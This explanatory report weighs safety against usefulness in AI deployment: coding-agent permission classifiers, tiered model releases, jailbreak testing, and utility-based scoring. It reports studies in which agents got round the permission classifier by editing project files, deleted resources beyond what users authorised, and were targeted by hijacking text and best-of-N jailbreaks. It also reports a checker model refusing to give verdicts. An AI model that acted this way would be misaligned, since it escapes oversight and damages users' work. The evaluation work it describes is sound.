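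For someone who reviews commands like the average tester, auto mode is probably better than manual approval in every respect. It misses far fewer dangerous commands and takes much less of the user's time. Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about three customers, that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. At business customers that have adopted auto mode, its users also complete about 25% more code changes, though the keenest users may have been more productive anyway. Auto mode could still be worse on false positives, which nobody has measured for human reviewers, or on cost, since some business customers pay for the classifier's computing.

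A careful user who would stop more than 89% of commands like those in the study misses fewer of them under manual approval but spends more time, so neither mode is better on both counts. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. It still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems, the live systems that customers depend on.

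Fewer users may fit this description than believe they do. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This was more common among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices. The sample was not representative, but developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

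The same person can also check an agent's work more closely on some tasks than on others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners, surveyed another 115, and found that how closely people checked an agent depended on the importance of the task, the possible consequences, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. One of Vorwerck's interviewees, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most work but verifies each action by hand when a session involves production systems. A rule about when to switch modes may therefore work better than a single company-wide setting.

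This habit complicates Anthropic's other comparison, which used real sessions from May and June. A model graded the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

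If people choose manual approval for production work, those sessions have more opportunities for production-level harm, whichever mode is safer. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity it tested, but people's tendency to choose manual approval for risky work could affect the results at those levels too. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other.

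The tester study avoids this problem because every tester faced a planted command, but the testers were not working on their own code. They had nothing to lose, and they lacked knowledge that a real user has, such as which files belong to a colleague and what the original request meant. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so recognising them did not require that knowledge. The study therefore did not test the decisions where a user should have the greatest advantage over a classifier.

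Anthropic also designed the study, measured its own product and published the result to justify the new default. But it brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo supplied attacks that Anthropic used to improve the classifier, then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

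In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack the agent in auto mode through text it read, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no checks, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The programmer Simon Willison, who had predicted a coding-agent security disaster for 2026, wrote that he would like to see more independent confirmation.

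### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote 128 routine maintenance requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files. Each request had a clear purpose but left something open, such as exactly which files to delete or how many. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, compared with 17% in Anthropic's own test.

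One reason is that many actions never reached the classifier. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file in the project folder, which tier 2 allows automatically. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% took this route. A summary by Machine Heart, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gives the counts behind the miss rate, and together with the published percentages they allow the misses to be divided up:

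| Route | Unauthorised actions | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reached the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Skipped it as project file edits | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Without the 51 file edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%, so the gap in coverage accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two tests. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52 actions came from real work, where somebody had found them objectionable. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side so that a forbidden action looked much like a permitted one. They write that the two results come from different workloads and do not contradict each other.

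The classifier also seemed to respond to how drastic an action looked. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it concerned a large group. It also blocked more harmless actions in high-risk settings, where its false positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Judging actions by how drastic they look is a reasonable way to spot danger, but it is little help in determining who owns a file.

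*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with newer versions of three products.

| Product | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

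These figures cover only actions that reached a checker, so Claude Code's 54% is comparable to the earlier 70.3%, not the 81%. The lower figure is weak evidence of improvement, because when Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, the checker missed 10 on one occasion and 16 on another. None of the three products' checkers blocked unauthorised actions significantly more often than authorised ones.

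The explanation is mostly missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. Under the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files, but the user had not mentioned this limit. A stronger model cannot reliably guess such a rule, but the person who made the request would know it. Anthropic's tester study could not measure this advantage. Neither group of researchers tested people on these tasks, so it is unknown how often users would apply what they know.

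Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and its false positive rate fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the added sentence, none proposed an unauthorised action. The share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

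Those sentences came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete, and people may not write such good ones. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that the participants wrote stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. A person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that happened.

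The agent could also ask for the missing rule. The Decoder reports that on complex tasks Claude stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and that 13% of its stops are to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them. This reduces interruptions, but on tasks like these it may remove the easiest way to find out what the user meant.

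### Do safety and usefulness conflict?

CaMeL, a defence against data leaks, works out the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so that text the agent reads later cannot change them. It lowers task completion on AgentDojo from 84% to 77%, a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks that the unprotected agent would have completed. This makes it a useful test of the claim in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that safety need not reduce capability. Unless a company would otherwise deploy nothing, it has to decide whether preventing the leaks is worth completing fewer tasks.

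A newer experiment had more mixed results. For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what changed. An AI model then uses that record to allow or block the command. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. In SABER, the obvious way to carry out a request would cause harm. In YoloFS-Ext, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys files, though this isn't apparent from the command.

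| | Harm, SABER | Safely completed, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safely completed, YoloFS-Ext |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Claude Code with Caper | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |

The first two rows use a simpler agent program than the last two, so only comparisons within each pair are fair. The auto mode tested here used an OpenAI model as its classifier and a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so its results may differ from those of the normal product.

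On SABER, Caper reduced harm by 13 percentage points but also reduced safe completions by about nine, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask. On YoloFS-Ext, safe completions more than tripled, because most tasks ended in damage without a check. Whether a safeguard reduces usefulness therefore depends on how often the work is dangerous and whether a task that destroyed something still counts as finished. Most everyday programming is harmless, so the drawbacks there would mainly be delays and false positives. Caper's approving model typically took about three seconds to decide on a command, and the isolated copy added about half a second to each command it allowed. Caper wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless tasks that Wu, Chen and colleagues had built to look identical to the dangerous ones.

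Within Claude Code, Caper did better than auto mode on all four measures. A stricter check does not usually improve all four. When Yang and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as Claude Code's classifier, misses fell from 10 of 24 to one. But the model had refused to give any second-stage verdicts, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, it wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

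Caper's advantage came from information about what a command does. When its approving model had only text, showing it the whole conversation as well as the command reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext from 44.1% to 17.6% but increased false positives from 52.0% to 61.8%. Showing it the command and a record of the command's changes, without the conversation, reduced harm to 1.0% with no false positives. This approach works only for effects that Caper can undo. Caper cannot recall a message or a payment, so it has to run commands without access to the outside world, and some of an agent's most useful work needs that access.

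## How can one model be released at several levels of risk?

A developer can offer several configurations of a model at once and decide who gets which, rather than give every user the same trade-off between safety and capability. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model at one price as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. In April it had let only selected security partners use a similar model, Mythos Preview. According to its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, new safeguards made a general release possible.

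### Three configurations

Anthropic wanted to limit *uplift*, meaning help with causing serious harm that a malicious person could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. It was most concerned about cybersecurity and biology. Honest professionals in those fields often need the same help as attackers. For example, a defender has to find the same software flaws as a criminal. Anthropic therefore planned one configuration for the public and one for each profession.

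| Configuration | What its users may do | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, for the public | Programming, office work and most research at full capability | Most biology and chemistry, and offensive cybersecurity, at that capability; some harmless requests as well |
| Mythos 5, for vetted cyber defenders | The same, plus finding and exploiting software flaws | Advanced biology, and protection against a vetted user who turns to attack |
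| Mythos 5, for vetted biologists | The same as the public, plus advanced biology and chemistry, such as designing drugs | Offensive cybersecurity, and protection against a vetted user who misuses the biology |

Each profession gets back only the capability its work requires. A criminal who stole a cybersecurity defender's account could use it to attack computers but would still face the biology safeguards.

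Biologists waited longest for access. Anthropic said in June that some would get it within weeks, but in August researchers in biology and chemistry still had only its weaker Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. By then, the first few participants had enrolled in an access programme that the company was developing with the US government. By November, vetted organisations in both professions could apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

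Dividing users in this way can work better than any single configuration. If everyone had to share one, Anthropic would have to either withhold exploit-finding from defenders or give it to criminals as well. But vetting can turn away an honest biologist or admit a dishonest one, and the benefit of dividing users shrinks as those errors become more common.

### How fallback works

Fable 5 relies on classifiers that check each request and can stop it from answering. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). They also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

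When a classifier flags a request to Fable in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. The app notifies the user and stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal for flagged requests unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

Let F be the value of Fable's answer to a harmless user and O the value of the weaker model's answer. The user loses F from a mistaken refusal but only F − O from a mistaken fallback to the weaker model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how much fallback helped on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Vals AI, which tests models, found that Fable scored 93% when Opus answered the flagged questions and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure.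 Fallback therefore supplied correct answers to more than a third of the questions.

The weaker model also answers people whose requests the classifier correctly flagged, so fallback is safe only if that model can't give them much dangerous help or its own safeguards stop it. Anthropic adjusts its use of fallback as its models improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable at long research tasks, while the stronger Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5.

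Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them shows how much the safeguards reduce performance on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that, of the versions released on 31 August, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In Fable's run, weaker models completed the cybersecurity and biology tasks that its classifiers flagged.

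### How hard are the safeguards to bypass?

A *universal jailbreak* is a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Outside organisations it asked to attack the cybersecurity classifiers didn't find one either. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

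A thousand hours is a modest amount of testing. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would rule out only rates above about one per 330 hours, with 95% confidence. Ten attackers working full time would reach that many hours in under two weeks. The institute's progress also suggests that an hour of expert work achieves more than an average hour.

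Another outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of the requests. But a developer can prepare for published techniques, so this test is weaker evidence about new ones. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

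### Thirty days of stored data

Anthropic wants to look across many requests to detect such attacks. One technique, best-of-N jailbreaking, submits hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a classifier has an independent 1% chance of missing each variation. The chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that checks all 300 together can recognise the attack, even though each request is only a minor variation on the last.

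Anthropic therefore began storing all requests to these models and their answers for 30 days. This affected businesses with zero-retention agreements, whose data Anthropic had not stored before, but not consumers, whose data it already kept. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company's staff cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in limited cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

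Some customers still found the loss of privacy too great. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Microsoft restricted internal use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because that would have meant handing over its private questions.

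Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to endanger its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Some didn't, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covers a competing approach that OpenAI presented in August. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

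At the end of August, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring will continue, but the data will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. If monitoring detects misuse as well there as it does in Anthropic's own storage, the new system could offer both the privacy of zero retention and the security of the 30-day rule. However, the customer will by default carry out any human review, and a company might be slower than Anthropic to act against its own employees.

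The new system was due to roll out in phases from the autumn. In November, 30-day retention was still the default, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but eligible customers could temporarily use Fable without retention for internal business purposes. The classifiers still check those customers' requests in real time. Until the new system reaches them, Anthropic is accepting weaker detection of attacks spread over many requests in exchange for more privacy, but only for customers it has approved.

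### What the 5% average hides

Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In the other sessions, Fable performed about as well as Mythos. Independent tests show that the average depends heavily on what people use the model for.

| Measurement | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---:|
| All user sessions (Anthropic) | under 5% |
| Intelligence Index, ten tests of useful tasks (Artificial Analysis) | about 8% |
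| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult questions from many fields | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for AI agents | about 35% |
| Biology and cybersecurity questions (Vals AI) | nearly 100% |

The top and bottom rows can both be right if biologists and security researchers are a small share of users. Suppose biologists accounted for 3% of sessions, and the classifiers flagged all of those sessions and 1% of everyone else's. The overall flag rate would be 0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 4%. A biologist who read that figure would expect occasional interruptions but find the model unusable for work.

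The same thing happened to Fable's overall score on Vals AI's index. Counting refusals as failures lowered its GPQA result by 38 percentage points but its overall score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a bug report from Mike Famulare, who models diseases at a Gates Foundation institute. He reported that in Claude Code, Fable fell back to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". One user's experience can't establish how common such failures were, but it shows that an individual's fallback rate can be far above the average.

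Fallback makes up for some of this loss, though less in research than in exams. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. This suggests that a biologist who wants new ideas would lose a lot by getting Opus instead, even if Opus does well on GPQA.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists therefore bore most of the downsides of an earlier release that mainly benefited other people. A developer comparing configurations should record usefulness separately for each group, because a single average cannot show who gained and who lost.

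### Did the August rewrite move the frontier?

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had consulted experts and rewritten the rules for allowed and forbidden content, describing harmless uses in more detail. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Users could now ask Fable to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, by then to Opus 5.

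There are two ways to get such a reduction. A simple model of a classifier gives each request a danger score s and blocks it if the score is above a threshold t:

false positive rate = P(s > t | harmless)

miss rate = P(s ≤ t | harmful)

Raising the threshold t blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Each value of t gives one pair of error rates, and changing t moves the system along the frontier these pairs form. A better classifier shifts the frontier because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly. The developer can then let fewer harmful requests through while blocking the same number of harmless ones.

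The following numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves with the same spread. The averages of the two curves are 2.5 standard deviations apart for the old classifier, 3.2 for the improved one and 3.8 for the much improved one.

| Classifier and threshold | Harmless requests blocked per 1,000 | Harmful requests let through per 1,000 |
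|---|---:|---:|
| Old classifier, strict threshold | 400 | 12 |
| Old classifier, looser threshold | 60 | 172 |
| Improved classifier | 60 | 50 |
| Much improved classifier | 60 | 12 |

Every other row has 85% fewer false positives than the first. The old classifier achieves this only by missing 14 times as many harmful requests. The much improved classifier achieves it with no extra misses, so it dominates the original set-up. The improved classifier misses fewer harmful requests than the old one at the same false positive rate, but still four times as many as the original set-up. A developer who switches from the original set-up to the improved classifier therefore moves the frontier outward and also moves along it.

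Anthropic's account of the August change contains elements of both. Anthropic says the classifier became better at distinguishing harmless requests from *dual-use* ones, which could serve good or harmful ends. Its diagram also shows the boundary moving through a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that the old classifier had blocked as a precaution. New rules and retraining could plausibly have improved the classifier. But Anthropic published no miss rate for either version, only an assurance that the new one would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure is compatible with every row of the invented table except the first.

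The published evidence therefore supports the claim of fewer interruptions but does not establish that the tradeoff between safety and capability improved. Anthropic could settle this by running both classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the results. It did publish both false-positive and false-negative rates for auto mode in Claude Code.

Even if Anthropic had only loosened the threshold, the classifier might have missed only a few more harmful requests. The original classifier blocked nearly everything, so a looser threshold would first let through the requests that looked safest, such as questions about a blood test. This is less reassuring against skilled attackers because, as Anthropic warns, they disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

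In August, Anthropic said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%, a drop that may have been partly due to harmful requests that the new classifier missed. When it later announced Fable 5.1, it said that the 85% was the fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists gained little under either description, because Fable still blocked most of their work.

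There is also less outside evidence on biology than on cybersecurity. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though the company had let outsiders review other risks.

Fable 5.1 had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of this drop came from Anthropic's decision to let the public use Fable to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Because that decision changed which requests are forbidden, the drop partly reflects a judgement about acceptable risk and can't be used to measure the classifier's accuracy.

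### Who should get access?

In October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program divided vetted users further, into three levels of access, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Liu, who enrolled in it and applied to Anthropic's (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). Neither company has to build a separate model for these users, because a developer that hosts a model can relax its safeguards for some accounts and restore them later.

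*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a general system of such tiers. Tier 1 is for learning and consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that increase with capability. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use these, for approved purposes, and their identity and usage are recorded. Assessors rate each system on four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the possible consequences in its field, and its purpose and safety record. They then assign the system to the highest tier that any of the four indicates.

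Applied strictly, this rule would probably put Fable 5 in tier 3 with Mythos 5, because a system's stated purpose can't lower the tier its capability requires. The public would then lose access to a model that Anthropic considers safe for general use with classifiers. An assessor who tested Fable with its classifiers on might put it in a different tier, since it made no progress on Anthropic's offensive cybersecurity tests in that condition, though those tests didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. A tier system therefore has to specify whether it rates the model or the deployment configuration.

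Toh and Jain also want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to define the tiers and oversee access. At present, Anthropic and OpenAI largely set the terms for their own models.

Vetting tends to favour large institutions, whoever does it. A university or drug company has a legal department, a biosafety committee and a record that a reviewer can check. An independent researcher may be just as trustworthy but have none of these. OpenAI limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to organisations in the United States. If the best models speed up research, such rules could put leading institutions further ahead.

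Toh and Jain acknowledge that open models spread capability and economic value beyond established firms, but argue that tiers 1 and 2 preserve this benefit. That is true for a student or small business whose needs a weaker model can meet, but not for a two-person biotechnology company competing with a vetted rival that has the stronger model.

Anthropic is responding by bringing in smaller defenders. It says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will give priority to maintainers of critical open-source software, infrastructure providers and safety testers. According to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), it has also set up a $35 million fund for open-source security and put Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. A small team using Claude Security benefits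 from the stronger model but cannot give it arbitrary instructions, so Anthropic has less need to vet the team. A similar product for biology would be harder to build because researchers' questions are difficult to predict, and a tool flexible enough to answer them would need many of the same safeguards as Fable.

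## How are preferences turned into a score?

The best of the six coding-agent configurations depends on λ, the number of percentage points of completed tasks the company would give up to avoid one more harm per 10,000 tasks. The company can find λ through multi-attribute utility elicitation, in which an interviewer works it out from hypothetical choices made by the person whose preferences count. The interviewer first finds out how that person values different levels of each attribute, then how much the attributes matter relative to each other, and combines the answers into one score. The method also works with more than two attributes and with preferences that no fixed exchange rate can describe.

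### Choosing between lotteries

A *utility* is a number for how much someone values an outcome. The usual scale gives 0 to the worst level of an attribute that the person would still consider and 1 to the best. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) explains the standard way to score the levels in between. An interviewer offers a choice between an intermediate level for certain and a gamble, or *lottery*, that gives the best level with probability p and the worst level otherwise. The utility of the intermediate level is the value of p at which the person has no preference between the two.

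Lotteries suit deployment decisions because an operator chooses a configuration without knowing exactly what will happen. Suppose the operator's choices follow a few consistency rules, such as preferring X to Z whenever they prefer X to Y and Y to Z. An analyst can then replace each possible outcome of a deployment with a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the operator values as much as that outcome. Combining these lotteries gives the deployment a single probability of the best outcome, which is its expected utility. The operator should choose the deployment with the highest expected utility.

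The X-TOS class, which designed a satellite to measure the upper atmosphere, used a version with lotteries on both sides. McManus and Ross (2004), in *"SSPARC Book" Material for Lecture 4*, reproduce part of the interview. One attribute was the span of latitudes that the data would cover, from 0° to 180°. The interview software asked the user to imagine a boat that could collect the same data but might never leave port because of a strike. He then chose between two options:

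- the satellite, with a 50% chance of covering 30° and a 50% chance of covering 0°;
- the boat, with a probability p of covering 180° and otherwise 0°.

He preferred the boat at p = 45% and the satellite at 10%. As the software narrowed the gap, he chose the satellite at 20% and the boat at 25%. The class did not expect the method to be accurate to better than five percentage points, so it stopped there and assumed that he was indifferent at 22.5%. The two options then have equal expected utility:

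0.5 × U(30°) = 0.225 × U(180°) = 0.225 × 1

U(30°) = 0.45

His answers fit any number from 0.40 to 0.50, so the first sixth of the range gave him almost half the value. Other attributes had differently shaped curves. His utility rose linearly with time near the equator, but fell steeply as soon as the altitude rose above its minimum.

The software company could interview a manager in the same way. One agent has a 50% chance of completing 75% of tasks and otherwise completes 30%. Another has a probability p of completing 90% and otherwise completes 30%. If the manager is indifferent between them at p = 37.5%, completing 75% of tasks has a utility of 0.75, which is on the straight line between the utilities of 30% and 90%. Indifference at p = 45% would make that utility 0.9, so completing more than 75% would add little.

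For simplicity, suppose both curves are straight lines. Task completion runs from 30% (utility 0) to 90% (utility 1), and serious harms per 10,000 tasks run from 40 (utility 0) to none (utility 1).

| Configuration | Utility of tasks, U_T | Utility of safety, U_S |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: read-only assistant | 0 | 0.975 |
| B: a human approves every action | 0.417 | 0.700 |
| C: sandbox without network access | 0.500 | 0.925 |
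| D: classifier, and a human approves the plan | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| E: classifier alone | 0.917 | 0.775 |
| F: no checks | 0.967 | 0 |

### What a swing weight measures

UK government guidance from 2024, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns against setting weights by asking how important one criterion is compared with another, such as asking the manager to compare safety with usefulness. Its example is a family choosing a car. Safety is very important to them, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have little influence on which one they buy.

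A *swing weight* is the value of moving one attribute from the worst to the best end of its range, relative to the same move on the others. To find it, the interviewer describes an imaginary agent that is at the worst end of both ranges, completing 30% of tasks and causing 40 harms. The manager can improve one attribute to its best level and has to say which. That swing gets 100 points, and the manager then gives the other swing points in proportion. If cutting harms from 40 to zero gets 100 points and raising task completion from 30% to 90% gets 50, the safety weight w is 100/150, or 0.67. The score is a weighted sum:

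U = (1 − w) × U_T + w × U_S

| Safety weight w | Value of the task swing relative to the harm swing | Best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.06 | more than 15.5 times | F |
| 0.06 to 0.625 | 0.6 to 15.5 times | E |
| 0.625 to 0.83 | 0.2 to 0.6 times | D |
| 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.1 to 0.2 times | C |
| above 0.91 | less than 0.1 times | A |

The manager who gave 100 and 50 points should therefore choose D. The boundaries are equivalent to those for λ, since λ = 1.5 × w/(1 − w). For example, the boundary at w = 0.625 corresponds to λ = 2.5.

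The shapes of the curves affect these boundaries too. If completing 75% of tasks has a utility of 0.9 and completing 85% has a utility of 0.97, D beats E at any safety weight above 0.41. A manager who gave both swings equal points would then choose D instead of E.

The meaning of a weight depends on the ranges of the scales. At w = 0.8, D has the highest score, 0.85, while E has 0.80. If someone sets the worst harm level at 400 instead of 40 and keeps the weight at 0.8, E scores 0.97 and D 0.94. The agents haven't changed, but the same weight now covers a range of 400 harms, so each harm counts a tenth as much. To express the original preference on the new scale, the manager would need a safety weight of about 0.976.

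Removing an option can have the opposite effect. With equal weights, E wins. If the company rules out F, resets the worst harm level to 12 (the highest among the remaining configurations) and keeps the equal weights, D wins, even though F was never a serious candidate. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (UK Government Analysis Function, 2024) uses the term *local scale* for a scale whose ends come from the available options. The ends of a *global scale* do not depend on the options, so the company can add or remove configurations without asking for the weights again.

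People answer differently when they can see the ranges. *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs*, a literature review, describes interviews by Fedyaeva and colleagues with 25 Russian healthcare decision-makers about drugs for rare diseases. The decision-makers rated the importance of ten criteria directly and also gave them swing weights, and the two methods produced different rankings.

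The choice of attributes can also distort the weights. Abbas gives the example of a house buyer who cares about total cost. The buyer should not also give weight to maintenance, which is already part of that cost. Similarly, if the actions a classifier wrongly blocks matter to the company only because they leave tasks unfinished, scoring both the false positive rate and task completion counts the same loss twice.

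### When safety and usefulness depend on each other

In a weighted sum, an improvement in safety is worth the same however useful the agent is. Abbas uses wealth and air to show how such an assumption can fail, since the money needed to make up for losing some air depends on how much air is left. Similarly, a company might see little value in making an agent safer if the agent completes almost none of its tasks.

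Comparing two lotteries can show whether a weighted sum fits someone's preferences. The first gives an even chance of an agent that is best on both attributes (90% of tasks completed, no harms) or worst on both (30%, 40 harms). The second gives an even chance of an agent that is useful but dangerous (90%, 40 harms) or safe but nearly useless (30%, no harms). Each completion rate and each number of harms has a 50% chance in both lotteries, so a weighted sum gives both an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the weights. If someone prefers one lottery to the other, a different formula is needed to represent their preferences.

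The decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa derived one that allows for such preferences:

K × U + 1 = (K × k_T × U_T + 1) × (K × k_S × U_S + 1)

Here k_T is the utility of an agent that is best on tasks and worst on safety, and k_S is the utility of the reverse. The interviewer asks for these two numbers separately, and they no longer have to add up to 1. The constant K follows from them, because the best agent on both attributes must have a utility of 1. With two attributes,

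K = (1 − k_T − k_S) / (k_T × k_S)

If the two constants add up to 1, K is zero and the formula turns into the weighted sum. If both are 0.2, K is 15, and the formula simplifies to

U = 0.2 × U_T + 0.2 × U_S + 0.6 × U_T × U_S

Most of the score now comes from the product, which is high only when both utilities are high. If both constants are 0.7, K is about −0.82, so the product lowers the score.

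| Configuration | Weighted sum, both weights 0.5 | Both constants 0.2 (K = 15) | Both constants 0.7 (K = −0.82) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| E | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.68 |

With K = 15, A and F lose more than half their scores because each is good on only one attribute. McManus and Ross describe this kind of user as dissatisfied with partial solutions. With K = −0.82, being good on one attribute already earns a high score. E scores highest in all three columns because it does well on both attributes.

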